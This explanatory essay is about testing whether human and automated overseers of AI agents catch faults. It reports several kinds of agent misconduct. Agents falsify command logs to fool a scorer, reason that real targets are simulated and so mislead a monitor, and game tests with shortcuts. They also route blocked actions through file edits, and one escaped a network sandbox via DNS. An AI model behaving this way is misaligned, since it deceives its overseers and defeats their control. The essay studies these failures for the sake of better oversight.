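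The text the model read still had some influence on its actions. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the target was a live machine on the public internet, the model abandoned its original route in every replay, although in 22% it looked for a simulated alternative. Anthropic also found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading. The written belief may have been closer to an excuse than a lie, and a supervisor reading it at the time would have struggled to tell either from an honest mistake.

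An agent's reasoning can mislead automated supervisors too. Anthropic ran the records of the Mythos 5 incident through a monitor, another AI model that reviews agents' records afterward. When the monitor could read the agent's reasoning, it flagged about 1% of the actions, because the repeated statements that everything was simulated led it to classify the actions as harmless. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

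Another of the incidents suggests that the reasoning should not always be hidden from the monitor. An unreleased research model broke into an outside company's system, then wrote that the company was real, and stopped. The monitor flagged this incident, but Anthropic thinks the monitor would probably have missed it if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it, because the actions alone did not look clearly harmful.

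A developer could run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and send a person any case where the results disagree. The Mythos 5 run would have stood out. This costs more and would probably raise more false alarms, which people might start to ignore, since Anthropic says they sometimes tune out repeated approval requests.

### Records that the agent can alter

OpenAI's agents also learned to falsify the record of their actions, which seems more reliable than their reasoning. They made the record show one command while the computer ran another. In one case the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the record shows "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in 96 of about 1,300 records, or roughly 7%.

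All the falsified entries they found were small trials, and setting up the trick left traces earlier in the same record. They could not rule out larger falsifications that were harder to find, and their search had missed at least one case they already knew about. The agents wanted to fool an automated scorer that they thought would read their records to check how they had solved the task, but OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check.

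The investigators relied heavily on AI readers, which they describe as often unreliable, because nobody could read so many long records in the six days they spent at OpenAI. They used about $400,000 in computing credits. The main reader was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered some of the agents under investigation. OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry and could remove confidential details. The investigators say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. Their finding that the agents shared messages and attacked together rests on a very large amount of evidence, but the exact percentages are less certain.

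A machine shop has a similar problem when it checks a worn lathe with a probe that moves on the lathe's own axes, so it takes a shaft out and measures it on a separate gauge. For an agent, the equivalent could be a list of outside connections kept by network equipment that the agent can't alter. Keeping that equipment out of reach may be difficult, since OpenAI's agents took control of the software store that was supposed to limit their access. But the list would be easy to check. It should be empty in a test that is supposed to have no internet access, and a person can see whether it is without reading anything the agent wrote.

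## Testing whether the person notices and stops a fault

A fault that gives a clear sign can still do damage, because the person may not be looking, or may look and do nothing. This is most likely when the system almost always works. Anyone who relies on an overseer can test for this directly by planting a harmless fault and recording whether the overseer catches it.

### Why people stop noticing

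During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines. They were well trained and had strong reasons to concentrate, but they missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he published his first results in 1948.

Mackworth's volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and pressed a button whenever it made a double jump. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* reports about 12 double jumps per half-hour, in sessions that usually lasted two hours. At one step a second, about one step in 150 was a double jump. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review written for a study of tank crews, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of the session. Many later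 experiments found a similar decline.

*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of this research, reports that a phone call, a half-hour break or performance feedback reduced or eliminated the volunteers' decline. Urging them to be especially attentive made no difference. A manager who tells a night guard to stay alert probably achieves nothing, but sending a replacement every half-hour might help.

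Researchers still disagree about why performance declines. People may become worse at telling a signal from normal activity, they may want stronger evidence before they report one, or they may just stop looking. In a 1969 experiment, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds, and the signal was a row in which one disc was slightly larger. When signals were more common, people caught a greater share of them but also raised more false alarms. As a session went on, people tended to catch fewer signals and raise fewer false alarms, but their ability to tell the rows apart stayed about the same, which means they had become more reluctant to report a signal.

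That reluctance can be reasonable. Someone who has approved 500 harmless commands in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too, but that expectation also makes them more likely to approve a dangerous one.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation leaves people with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. In a process plant, that often means watching for rare failures and taking over when one occurs. Operators who seldom run the process by hand lose the skill, so they are out of practice when they most need it. They also need time to learn what the plant has been doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for this, but an operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm does not have that time.

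Bainbridge concluded that nobody can watch effectively for a rare event for more than about half an hour, so an automatic alarm has to detect it. Someone then has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Operators can also trust automation too little. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

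Other work can also draw an overseer's attention away. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on this effect, called automation complacency, in 2010. In one of the main experiments, from 1993, people did two simulated cockpit tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and occasionally failed. They noticed about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. The problem largely disappeared when watching the gauges was their only task. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

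A night attendant may therefore miss a fault from having too little to do or too much. The guard on an empty site may get bored, while the attendant who spends 80% of the night repairing 12 machines has little attention left for anything else.

### The safety operator in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if needed. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

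The operator had been watching a television programme on her phone and looked back at the road about a second before the impact. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. She was already at the controls, so noticing the hazard was the only part of the response time where she failed.

The investigators gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for assessing risks inadequately, overseeing its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency. Uber had originally put two people in each car but later removed one. It could review footage of its operators afterwards but rarely did. Watching a sample might have revealed the problem months earlier, without planting a fault.

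Some companies, including Waymo, have since stopped relying on someone in the driver's seat to watch the road, and carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's remote staff give advice when a car signals for it, but the car has to brake for itself. The staff don't have to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving, but they can't help with a hazard that the car fails to recognise. In most cars with driver assistance, the driver still has to supervise. A camera can check that the driver's eyes are on the road, but the driver may still not be paying attention.

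### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. By default, it used to show a permission prompt asking for the developer's approval before these actions. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans. In this mode, an AI classifier approves or blocks actions that could do harm. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic justified the change partly with a large planted-fault test.

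Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew it was an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

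The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The other figures in this table follow from those counts.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
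| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This fits the research on attention, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so unless the experimenters chose at random when the dangerous command appeared, part of the drop may reflect who reached the later prompts.

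Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want the classifier to win, since auto mode lets customers leave agents running for longer. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful, but having no code of their own to lose may have made them less careful. A developer whose own database is at risk might do much better than 13.6%.

Anthropic's account also doesn't give the number of harmless commands that each side blocked. A reviewer who rejected every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones but made the agent useless. Still, the testers missed so many dangerous commands that a few extra false alarms from the classifier would not change the result much.

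Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because an AI model graded the sessions and users had chosen their own mode, so those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work.

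### What a 97% approval rate can show

A high approval rate alone proves little about whether people review permission prompts carefully. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all prompts. Claude Code users approve 97%, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click through by reflex, which may be true.

Reviewers with the same approval rate can also catch very different shares of the dangerous commands. One who ignores the text and rejects 3% of prompts at random approves 97% and catches only 3% of the dangerous commands. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects it along with 29 harmless ones also approves 97%, but catches every dangerous command. Testers can tell the two reviewers apart only if they know which commands were dangerous, as they do when they have planted the faults themselves.

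Users behave differently when Claude Code presents a whole plan before starting work, and reject 39% of plans. A user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so this figure doesn't measure how many dangerous plans users catch. It does suggest that people will read and object when a proposal comes at a natural pause and concerns a decision they care about.

Permission prompts often give users too little information to judge what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble involving agents and files, and found that the user's review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information, and some reports had both problems. For example, a prompt may ask for permission to run a setup script and show only its name.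 Approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in the file, so even an alert user would have to open the script to judge it.

People who check code carefully do not necessarily check approval prompts carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. A reviewer who reads every line of the finished code can miss a command that deleted a file or sent a password elsewhere, because these actions may leave no trace in the code.

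Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving more actions without close review, for six of the seven types of action in the survey.

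Developers who inspected the exact changes an agent had made were more careful with four types of action, including destructive commands and access to passwords, but they may have been more cautious to begin with. Wu and colleagues relied on self-reports from a sample that was not representative, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. Research on the subject is also very new, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026) found no earlier study of how developers decide on individual requests.

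### How much the person adds to the classifier

A company might keep both checks, so that an action goes ahead only if the classifier and a person both allow it. If their errors were independent, the person would miss the same share of the commands the classifier allowed as of all the others. Multiplying the two miss rates gives the share that gets past both:

0.110 × 0.864 = 0.095

If the classifier's and the person's errors were independent, adding a person who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands would cut the misses from 11.0% to 9.5%. The gain in Anthropic's experiment was smaller. The classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those instead of the expected 16 or so. That left 110 commands, or 10.4%, that both missed. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been hard for people to catch too.

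An overseer who caught 90% of what the classifier missed would cut the misses to 1.1%, so a person could help in principle. But with the classifier in place, the testers come close to the definition of nominal oversight, because removing them would change the outcome for six dangerous commands in 1,053. Without the classifier, removing them would let through all 143 that they blocked, so how much the same person matters can depend on what other checks are in place.

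Unlike the testers, who worked on someone else's project, real users know what they meant by a request. If a developer asks an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code), the agent may start deleting branches on a shared server when the developer meant only the copies on their laptop. The developer can recognise the mistake at once, while a classifier has to infer the intention from the request. The experiment therefore probably underestimates what an attentive owner could add.

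### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

People can also supervise an agent by watching it work and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. The share of turns that users interrupted also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

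Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. Beginners approve each step in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, the fall in manual approvals overstates the loss of oversight. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* was more skeptical, stating in a subheading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

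Users' reasons for interrupting help show what the rise is evidence of. The most common reason, at 32%, was to give the agent missing technical information or correct it. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened when an agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% did so because it was about to run a risky command. Interruptions are therefore good evidence that users are following the work, but weaker evidence that they would stop a dangerous command, especially one that takes effect as fast as the deletion at PocketOS.

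Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Software is easier to supervise than much other work because a developer can run the code to see whether it works. A lawyer checking an agent's research may have to repeat much of it, so programmers' habits may not apply to other fields.

### What the classifier misses

The classifier also misses some faults. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

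In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic warned that auto mode did not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems, and in August it still advised people to review changes to important live systems themselves.

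*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on deliberately ambiguous tasks. The user's goal was clear, but the request didn't specify which files or systems the agent could touch, or how much damage was acceptable. Auto mode failed to stop 81.0% of the actions that went too far.

Part of the reason was that many of the actions never reached the classifier. Auto mode let agents edit files inside the project folder without a check, since developers can usually undo such edits. But agents sometimes used an edit to do what a blocked command would have done, and 36.8% of the actions that changed anything were made this way. Even among the 160 actions the classifier examined, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

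The 81.0% and the 11.0% from August are compatible, because the tasks were very different and Anthropic changed the classifier in between. Ji and colleagues say their test was a different workload from ordinary use. But the higher figure is more of a concern for a company whose staff give vague instructions. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, also helped Anthropic find attacks that got past the classifier. After improvements, the classifier's miss rate on a deliberately hostile test set fell from 12% to 7%.

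In another commissioned test, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude models in auto mode with hidden instructions succeeded. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of AI tools, responded that he would like more independent confirmation. The classifier needs planted-fault tests as much as the person does, preferably run by people who did not build it.

### Amazon's case against routine approval

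Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, has argued that companies overrate human approval. In an interview for *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance* (Lyons, 2026), he described new hospital staff who respond to every beeping machine, stop responding after enough false alarms, and eventually miss a real emergency. He likewise expects people who approve an agent's actions one after another to start well, then do an adequate job, and soon do a poor one.

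Brandwine would keep human approval but use it "judiciously, where you absolutely need it". Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a day and ten of them affect a live system or can't be undone. In an hour, a person could spend six minutes on each of those ten, or 3.6 seconds on each of the 1,000, which is barely enough to read a command. If the person reviews only the ten, the company depends on software to sort the actions correctly, because the reviewer never sees a dangerous action that the software puts in the other 990.

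Amazon instead keeps track of who is responsible. The Next Web, a technology news site, reports that each agent has its own identity and that the logs record which employee it acted for. Whoever deployed an agent remains responsible if it causes an outage. This may make people more careful about what they let agents do, but it does not stop a fault already under way. Amazon also limits each agent's permissions and prohibits certain destructive actions.

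Amazon sells tools for running agents and benefits if customers need fewer people to supervise them. Its own practice is also more mixed than Brandwine's argument might suggest. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes how Amazon began requiring senior engineers to review AI-assisted changes after a series of incidents. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI tools directly, and that an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent took from an outdated internal page. Brandwine's argument is compatible with these reviews if the engineers check a small number of finished changes and have time to read them. Amazon could measure how much they catch.

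### How airports test their baggage screeners

Airports have used planted faults for decades. Threat image projection is software that inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener, who doesn't know which threats are artificial, has to report them all. The software then shows the screener that the item was a test, or that they missed one, and records each person's results.

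This gives screeners the feedback that helped Mackworth's volunteers, and it makes threats less rare. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several experiments in which people who trained with frequent signals did better afterwards, even when signals became scarce. Planting a few faults may therefore improve an overseer's performance as well as measure it.

The results depend partly on how often the test plants a fault. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for certain objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. A company that plants a fault in every tenth prompt is therefore likely to overestimate how many faults people catch in real work. Anthropic's test, with one dangerous command per session, came closer to real working conditions.

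Projected images test only whether the screener reads the X-ray correctly. Investigators test a whole checkpoint by sending people through with hidden items. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover teams from the US Department of Homeland Security got mock explosives or weapons through in 67 of 70 attempts. An AI company similarly needs to test both whether the overseer notices a bad command and whether the agent stops when the overseer presses the stop button.

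### Running a planted-fault test

The tester first picks faults that the overseer is supposed to catch and that would matter if missed. In a machine shop, the day shift could put a shaft 0.06 mm too thick among the parts the night technician measures. For an AI agent, the tester could change the text of a permission prompt, as Anthropic did, or add a false entry to a list of outside connections that should be empty. The tester should include both obvious and subtle faults, and some that the automatic checks are known to miss, since the person could add most by catching those.

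A test fault must be harmless even if nobody catches it. Showing the overseer a command that deletes a database is safe only if approving it runs nothing. A shop can sound a fire alarm without lighting a fire. If it plants a shaft that is too thick, it must secretly mark the shaft so that it never reaches a customer. Someone who knows about the test should be ready to end it, particularly if the overseer might call the fire brigade or try to open a machine door.

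The overseer should know that tests happen but not when. The tester can choose times at random across the whole shift, including the last hour and the busiest one, because a test at the start of the night would miss the decline that Mackworth found. A good time for a test is while the attendant is repairing another machine. A test announced in advance measures how well people perform when they are trying, which is useful for training but is weak evidence of how they perform on an ordinary night shift.

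For each fault, the tester records when it appeared, when the overseer noticed it, and when the system stopped. Catching the fault after the harm would have been done counts as a miss. If the overseer notices but doesn't stop the system, the tester should find out why. OpenAI's staff noticed their agents' forbidden messages but let the test go on, which would have counted as a success if the tester scored only noticing.

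The tester must also count false alarms. Signal detection theory, which researchers developed to separate a person's ability from their willingness to report, combines the two in a measure called d′:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of planted faults the overseer stops, F is the share of harmless events they stop, and z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. An overseer who stops 90% of planted faults and 1% of harmless events has a d′ of about 3.6. One who stops 90% of the faults and half of the harmless events has a d′ of only about 1.3, because they catch many of the faults just by stopping so often. A company may still prefer the more cautious overseer if stopping causes little disruption, but it should know that this person is worse at telling faults from harmless events.

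A small test can't show that an overseer rarely misses faults. If they catch all *n* planted faults, the highest plausible miss rate, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For 20 faults, that is about 14%. To show that the miss rate is below 5%, the overseer has to catch 59 in a row, and for 1%, 299. At one planted fault a week, 59 would take more than a year. A company can reach that number sooner by combining results from several people who do the same job, but the average may hide one person who misses nearly everything.

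It takes fewer tests to show that oversight fails than to show that it works. An overseer who would catch 90% of faults has a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing five in a row, so a small shop can learn from a few tests that its arrangement doesn't work.

To measure what the person contributes, the tester should record what the automatic checks would have done with the same faults. If a night technician stops 18 of 20 faults, but the machine would have stopped 17 of those by itself, the technician has added only one. The technician may still be worth having for one or two extra faults, if those are the expensive ones.

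Planted faults can do harm. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because the operator will stop trusting it. Telling the overseer straight after each test that the fault was planted should limit this, as it does for baggage screeners. People may also dismiss a real fault as another test, much as the Claude models treated real companies' systems as part of a simulation. The safest rule is to respond to every fault as if it were real, and nobody should be marked down for stopping a system that turned out to be fine.

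People may also resent the tests if managers use them mainly to assign blame. A technician who misses six of ten planted thick shafts may be measuring too few parts, working with a bad gauge, or covering too many machines. The shop can change one of these and plant ten more thick shafts to see whether the technician catches more.

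## Running software agents with no human reviewer

A company that finds its reviewer catches very little can drop the review or try to improve it. Some programming teams have dropped it. Their agents write code that reaches customers without anyone reading it, and the teams rely on automatic checks to find faults.

### How programmers borrowed the factory's name

*Software Factories, Light and Dark* (Osmani, 2026) traces the term "software factory" to a 1968 paper by Bob Bemer, when the hope was to produce programs the way a plant produces car parts. In January 2026 the entrepreneur Dan Shapiro published *The Five Levels*, a scale of AI-assisted programming that runs from 0 to 5 and is modelled on the US government's levels of driving automation. At level 3, AI writes most of the code and the programmer reviews it full time. At level 4, the programmer works more like a manager and agrees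 plans that agents carry out.

Shapiro calls Level 5 the "dark software factory", after Fanuc's plant. He describes it as "a black box that turns specs into software" (quoted in Willison 2026, *The Five Levels*). He knew only a handful of people who worked this way, in teams of fewer than five.

In a lights-out workshop, staff test the cutting program on the day shift, and the machine repeats it all night. But at level 5, the agents also write the program. The workshop equivalent would be a lathe that cut a different part every night from a program nobody had tested.

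### StrongDM's method

StrongDM sells software that controls which of a company's systems each employee can use. Its chief technology officer, Justin McCarthy, founded its AI team with two other people in July 2025. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) writes that the team's rules forbid people from writing or reviewing the code.

People still decide what to build and write a specification, which agents turn into code. At first the team relied on ordinary tests, which are short programs that run a piece of code and check the result. The agents soon took shortcuts. If a test checks only whether a function returns "true", an agent can pass it by writing the single line "return true", without making the function do anything useful. An agent that can edit the test files can also rewrite a test to match faulty code.

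The team therefore moved from tests to scenarios, which are stories about someone using the finished product from beginning to end. For example, a new employee asks for access to a shared folder, gets it, and loses it on leaving the company. The team often keeps its scenarios outside the codebase, much as the engineers testing a tool-wear monitor hold back recordings from some of the tools.

These scenarios involve other companies' services, because StrongDM's product manages permissions in them. The team built imitations of Okta (which handles logins), Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. According to *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software without even looking* (Willison, 2026), an agent received a service's public documentation and wrote a program that responded as the service would. Jay Taylor, who created the imitations, aimed to make each one fully compatible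 with the published software that developers use to connect to the real service. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against the imitations without usage charges, and can test failures that would be dangerous on a live service.

A language model then judges whether each run would probably have satisfied the user. McCarthy calls the share of satisfactory runs "satisfaction". The agents revise the code and rerun the scenarios until the results are good enough, though McCarthy gives no pass mark.

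A single percentage can hide a serious fault. Suppose the team runs each of 200 scenarios five times and the judge accepts 970 of the 1,000 runs, so satisfaction is 97%. The 30 failures might be scattered across many scenarios or come from six scenarios that fail every time. If one of those six is the one where an employee leaves the company and keeps access to its files, the product isn't fit to sell.

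### What has happened since

There is little evidence about how such software performs in use. Willison visited StrongDM's team in October 2025, when the team was three months old, and found its working demonstrations very convincing. But a demonstration can only show that software can work. It doesn't measure how often the software fails, and McCarthy doesn't say how many faults customers found.

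Osmani also reports a worse outcome, described by Dex Horthy, a co-founder of the software company HumanLayer. Horthy ran a fully automated software factory for about four months while nobody looked at the code, and it ended in a major failure that took painstaking debugging by hand. The case shows that such a factory can run for months before its owners discover a serious problem. Because it is a secondhand account of one team's experience, with no defect count, it can't show how often these factories fail.

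Osmani doubts that better models alone will solve this. Developers can train a model to pass a test because the result arrives in seconds. The consequences of a badly organised program may take months or years to appear, which makes good organisation much harder to reward in training.

### Matching the checks to the workshop's

Most parts of a software factory have a rough counterpart beside a machine tool.

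| Software factory | Workshop | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Drawing | A drawing gives tolerances, while a specification in ordinary language leaves gaps |
| Scenario | Touch probe | A probe returns a measurement, while a scenario needs someone or something to judge the result |
| Simulated service | Trial cut in cheap material | The owner of the real service can change it at any time |
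| Limits on permissions, time and attempts | Limit switch | An agent may find a way round the limit |
| Holding back a new version | Safe stop | This works only before the release |

McCarthy focuses on the checks and doesn't describe any limits on the agents, although StrongDM may well have some. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, recommends writing these limits down before every run. The list should include the tools the agent may use, a budget for its time and attempts, and the condition under which it must stop.

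If a new version fails its scenarios, the team can keep the old version in use, and waiting does no further harm. After a release, restoring the old version prevents more errors but can't recover a file that a former employee has already downloaded.

Nothing in the workshop corresponds to an agent that rewrites its own test, since a lathe can't alter the micrometer. A probe that moves on the machine's own axes shares their errors, which is partly like having a model judge code written by a similar model. *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, a Stanford Law School commentary, criticizes StrongDM for relying on such a judge. A human tester is useful partly because they bring different assumptions from the programmer's. When one language model judges another's code, both may overlook the same mistake.

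### What 300 passes can prove

Suppose the team draws 300 independent scenarios at random from the ways customers use the product, and the product passes them all. The formula for an overseer who catches every planted fault also gives the highest failure rate, p, that fits this result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The upper bound is therefore about 1%, so a perfect score is consistent with anywhere from zero to about 100 failures in 10,000 uses. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. The team would need about 30,000 passes in a row to lower the bound to one failure in 10,000 uses.

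A system that runs 3,000 scenarios an hour could finish 30,000 runs in ten hours, but the runs need to cover different situations. Running the same 300 scenarios 100 times each would show that the product handles those 300 situations reliably, and very little about any others. Near-copies cause the same problem. If the 300 scenarios are 30 variations on each of ten stories, and the variations pass or fail together, the team has in effect ten results, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 26%.

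The bound also applies only to uses like those tested. If 2% of real uses are of a kind that no scenario includes, and the product fails every one, customers will see 200 failures in 10,000 uses despite the perfect score. This matters particularly for a security product, because an attacker looks for a request that gets through and can repeat it at will, even if ordinary customers would make it only once in ten million uses.

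The bound also depends on how many failures the judging model detects. If it detects only half of them, the bound doubles to about 2%. If it never detects a particular kind of failure, 300 passes provide no evidence about how often that kind occurs.

The most serious problem arises when agents can see the scenarios or adapt to them. The calculation assumes the team wrote the product first and then tested it once, whereas StrongDM's agents keep revising until the results are good. Suppose every version they write fails in 2% of uses. One version has about a 0.23% chance of passing all 300 scenarios. But if the agents write 300 versions with unrelated faults, the chance that at least one passes is about 50%. Without any agent cheating, the team would then release a product with twice the failure rate that the bound allows.

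Agents that learn why each scenario failed can pass much faster by fixing only those cases. Keeping the scenarios out of the codebase makes this harder, but agents can still learn something about a scenario from each failure report. A team can keep the bound valid by keeping one set of scenarios hidden and running it once, on the version it intends to release. If that version fails, the team needs a new set to test the repaired version.

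A program may also behave differently if it can recognise a test. Willison published a screenshot of StrongDM's imitation of Slack, in which the simulated employees have numbered account names and introduce themselves with messages built from one template. Software could easily learn to spot them.

### Whether to drop a reviewer who catches little

Willison first asked how skipping review could be sensible when language models make such strange mistakes. The hidden scenarios impressed him, and he compared them to aggressive testing by an outside quality team, which is expensive but very effective in ordinary software. Osmani explains why teams are tempted to drop the reviewer. Writing and testing code now take very little effort, but human attention doesn't grow with the number of agents, so unfinished work builds up waiting for review.

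Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes a year, 20 of them contain a serious fault, and the automatic checks catch 18 of those faults. In Anthropic's experiment, testers blocked about 14% of dangerous commands. A reviewer who caught the same share of the two remaining faults would find about one every three and a half years. Reviewing each change for 15 minutes would take 250 hours a year, and the team might well prevent more faults by spending those hours on new scenarios.

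But that experiment tested permission prompts, and someone reading finished code may do much better. A reviewer who caught 90% of serious faults would find almost two a year. The team has to measure what share of faults its own reviewer catches before it can make this argument.

Dropping the reviewer doesn't necessarily save money, because the AI use could cost enough to pay for one. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI use has room for improvement. Willison puts that at $20,000 a month per engineer and says the method would interest him far less at that price.

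A reviewer's catch rate also doesn't measure what they learn from reading the code. Osmani uses "comprehension debt" for the growing gap between the code that exists and the code anyone understands. Someone who has read every change has a better idea of where to look when the product fails, even if they missed the fault in review. The plant operators Bainbridge described lost their skill in a similar way once they stopped running the process by hand. A team could measure this benefit by planting a fault in a test copy of the product and timing how long its engineers take to find it.

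The Stanford commentary adds legal objections. If an access-control product fails because of an error that nobody saw, liability might fall on the engineers who designed the factory, the company whose model wrote the code, or the company that sold the product. A customer who asks how StrongDM checked its software may get an honest answer about satisfaction scores but be unable to use it, because no industry standard defines a sufficient score. Contracts for such products still contain disclaimers drafted for software that people wrote and reviewed. The commentary suggests that vendors could instead offer a warranty tied to their test results, but predicts that insurers and investors would resist.

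The commentary overstates one point when it claims that no human wrote the test that validated a given piece of software, since it also describes StrongDM's staff as curating the scenarios. A company can name the people who chose the scenarios and approved the release, but it is harder to establish whether they knew enough to approve it. The commentary accepts that agents may write better code than people do. The main risk it describes is that nobody will know how to repair that code when it fails.

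Osmani would decide job by job, letting an agent run unattended if the check on its work is easy to run, frequent and hard to fake. Horthy's example is close to ordinary lights-out machining. An agent corrects one kind of small flaw each night and proposes a change short enough for the team to read in the morning.

Osmani wants a person to stay involved in work on login systems, billing and public interfaces, because mistakes there are serious and automatic checks may miss them. He would have that person do much of their work before the agents start, by reading a 200-line plan instead of 2,000 lines of code afterwards. Claude Code users readily reject plans, which suggests that people can review them with some care.

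Osmani also asks how quickly a team would notice an agent's mistake and how cleanly the team could undo it. By that standard, rebuilding a payment system with strong tests and easy rollback may need less supervision than writing documentation that nobody can check against a reliable source. Dropping a reviewer who adds little is reasonable when faults show up quickly and the team can reverse them. StrongDM's product is a poor candidate for this, because a mistake in access control may go unnoticed until someone exploits it, and the company can't reverse the resulting leak.

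### OpenAI's containment and its 35-second halt

OpenAI has a similar problem with the models it is training, whose agents take far more actions than staff could review one at a time. In one project, 10,000 agents worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluid flow. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the safeguards the company uses from training to release.

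According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's published safety measures, the company doesn't yet rely on a model's good behaviour alone to prevent harm during research. It trains its frontier models, the most advanced ones, without a live internet connection. Each agent works with restricted permissions inside a virtual machine (software that acts as a separate computer), and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Groups of OpenAI's strongest models repeatedly try to break through these barriers. If monitoring software detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts security staff and automatically stops the job.

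An earlier set of barriers had failed within weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described new controls designed so that breaking one component would not by itself open a route to the internet. On 20 September, an agent working on a search task found a route anyway by sending questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that this was the first such escape OpenAI had reported since the August changes.

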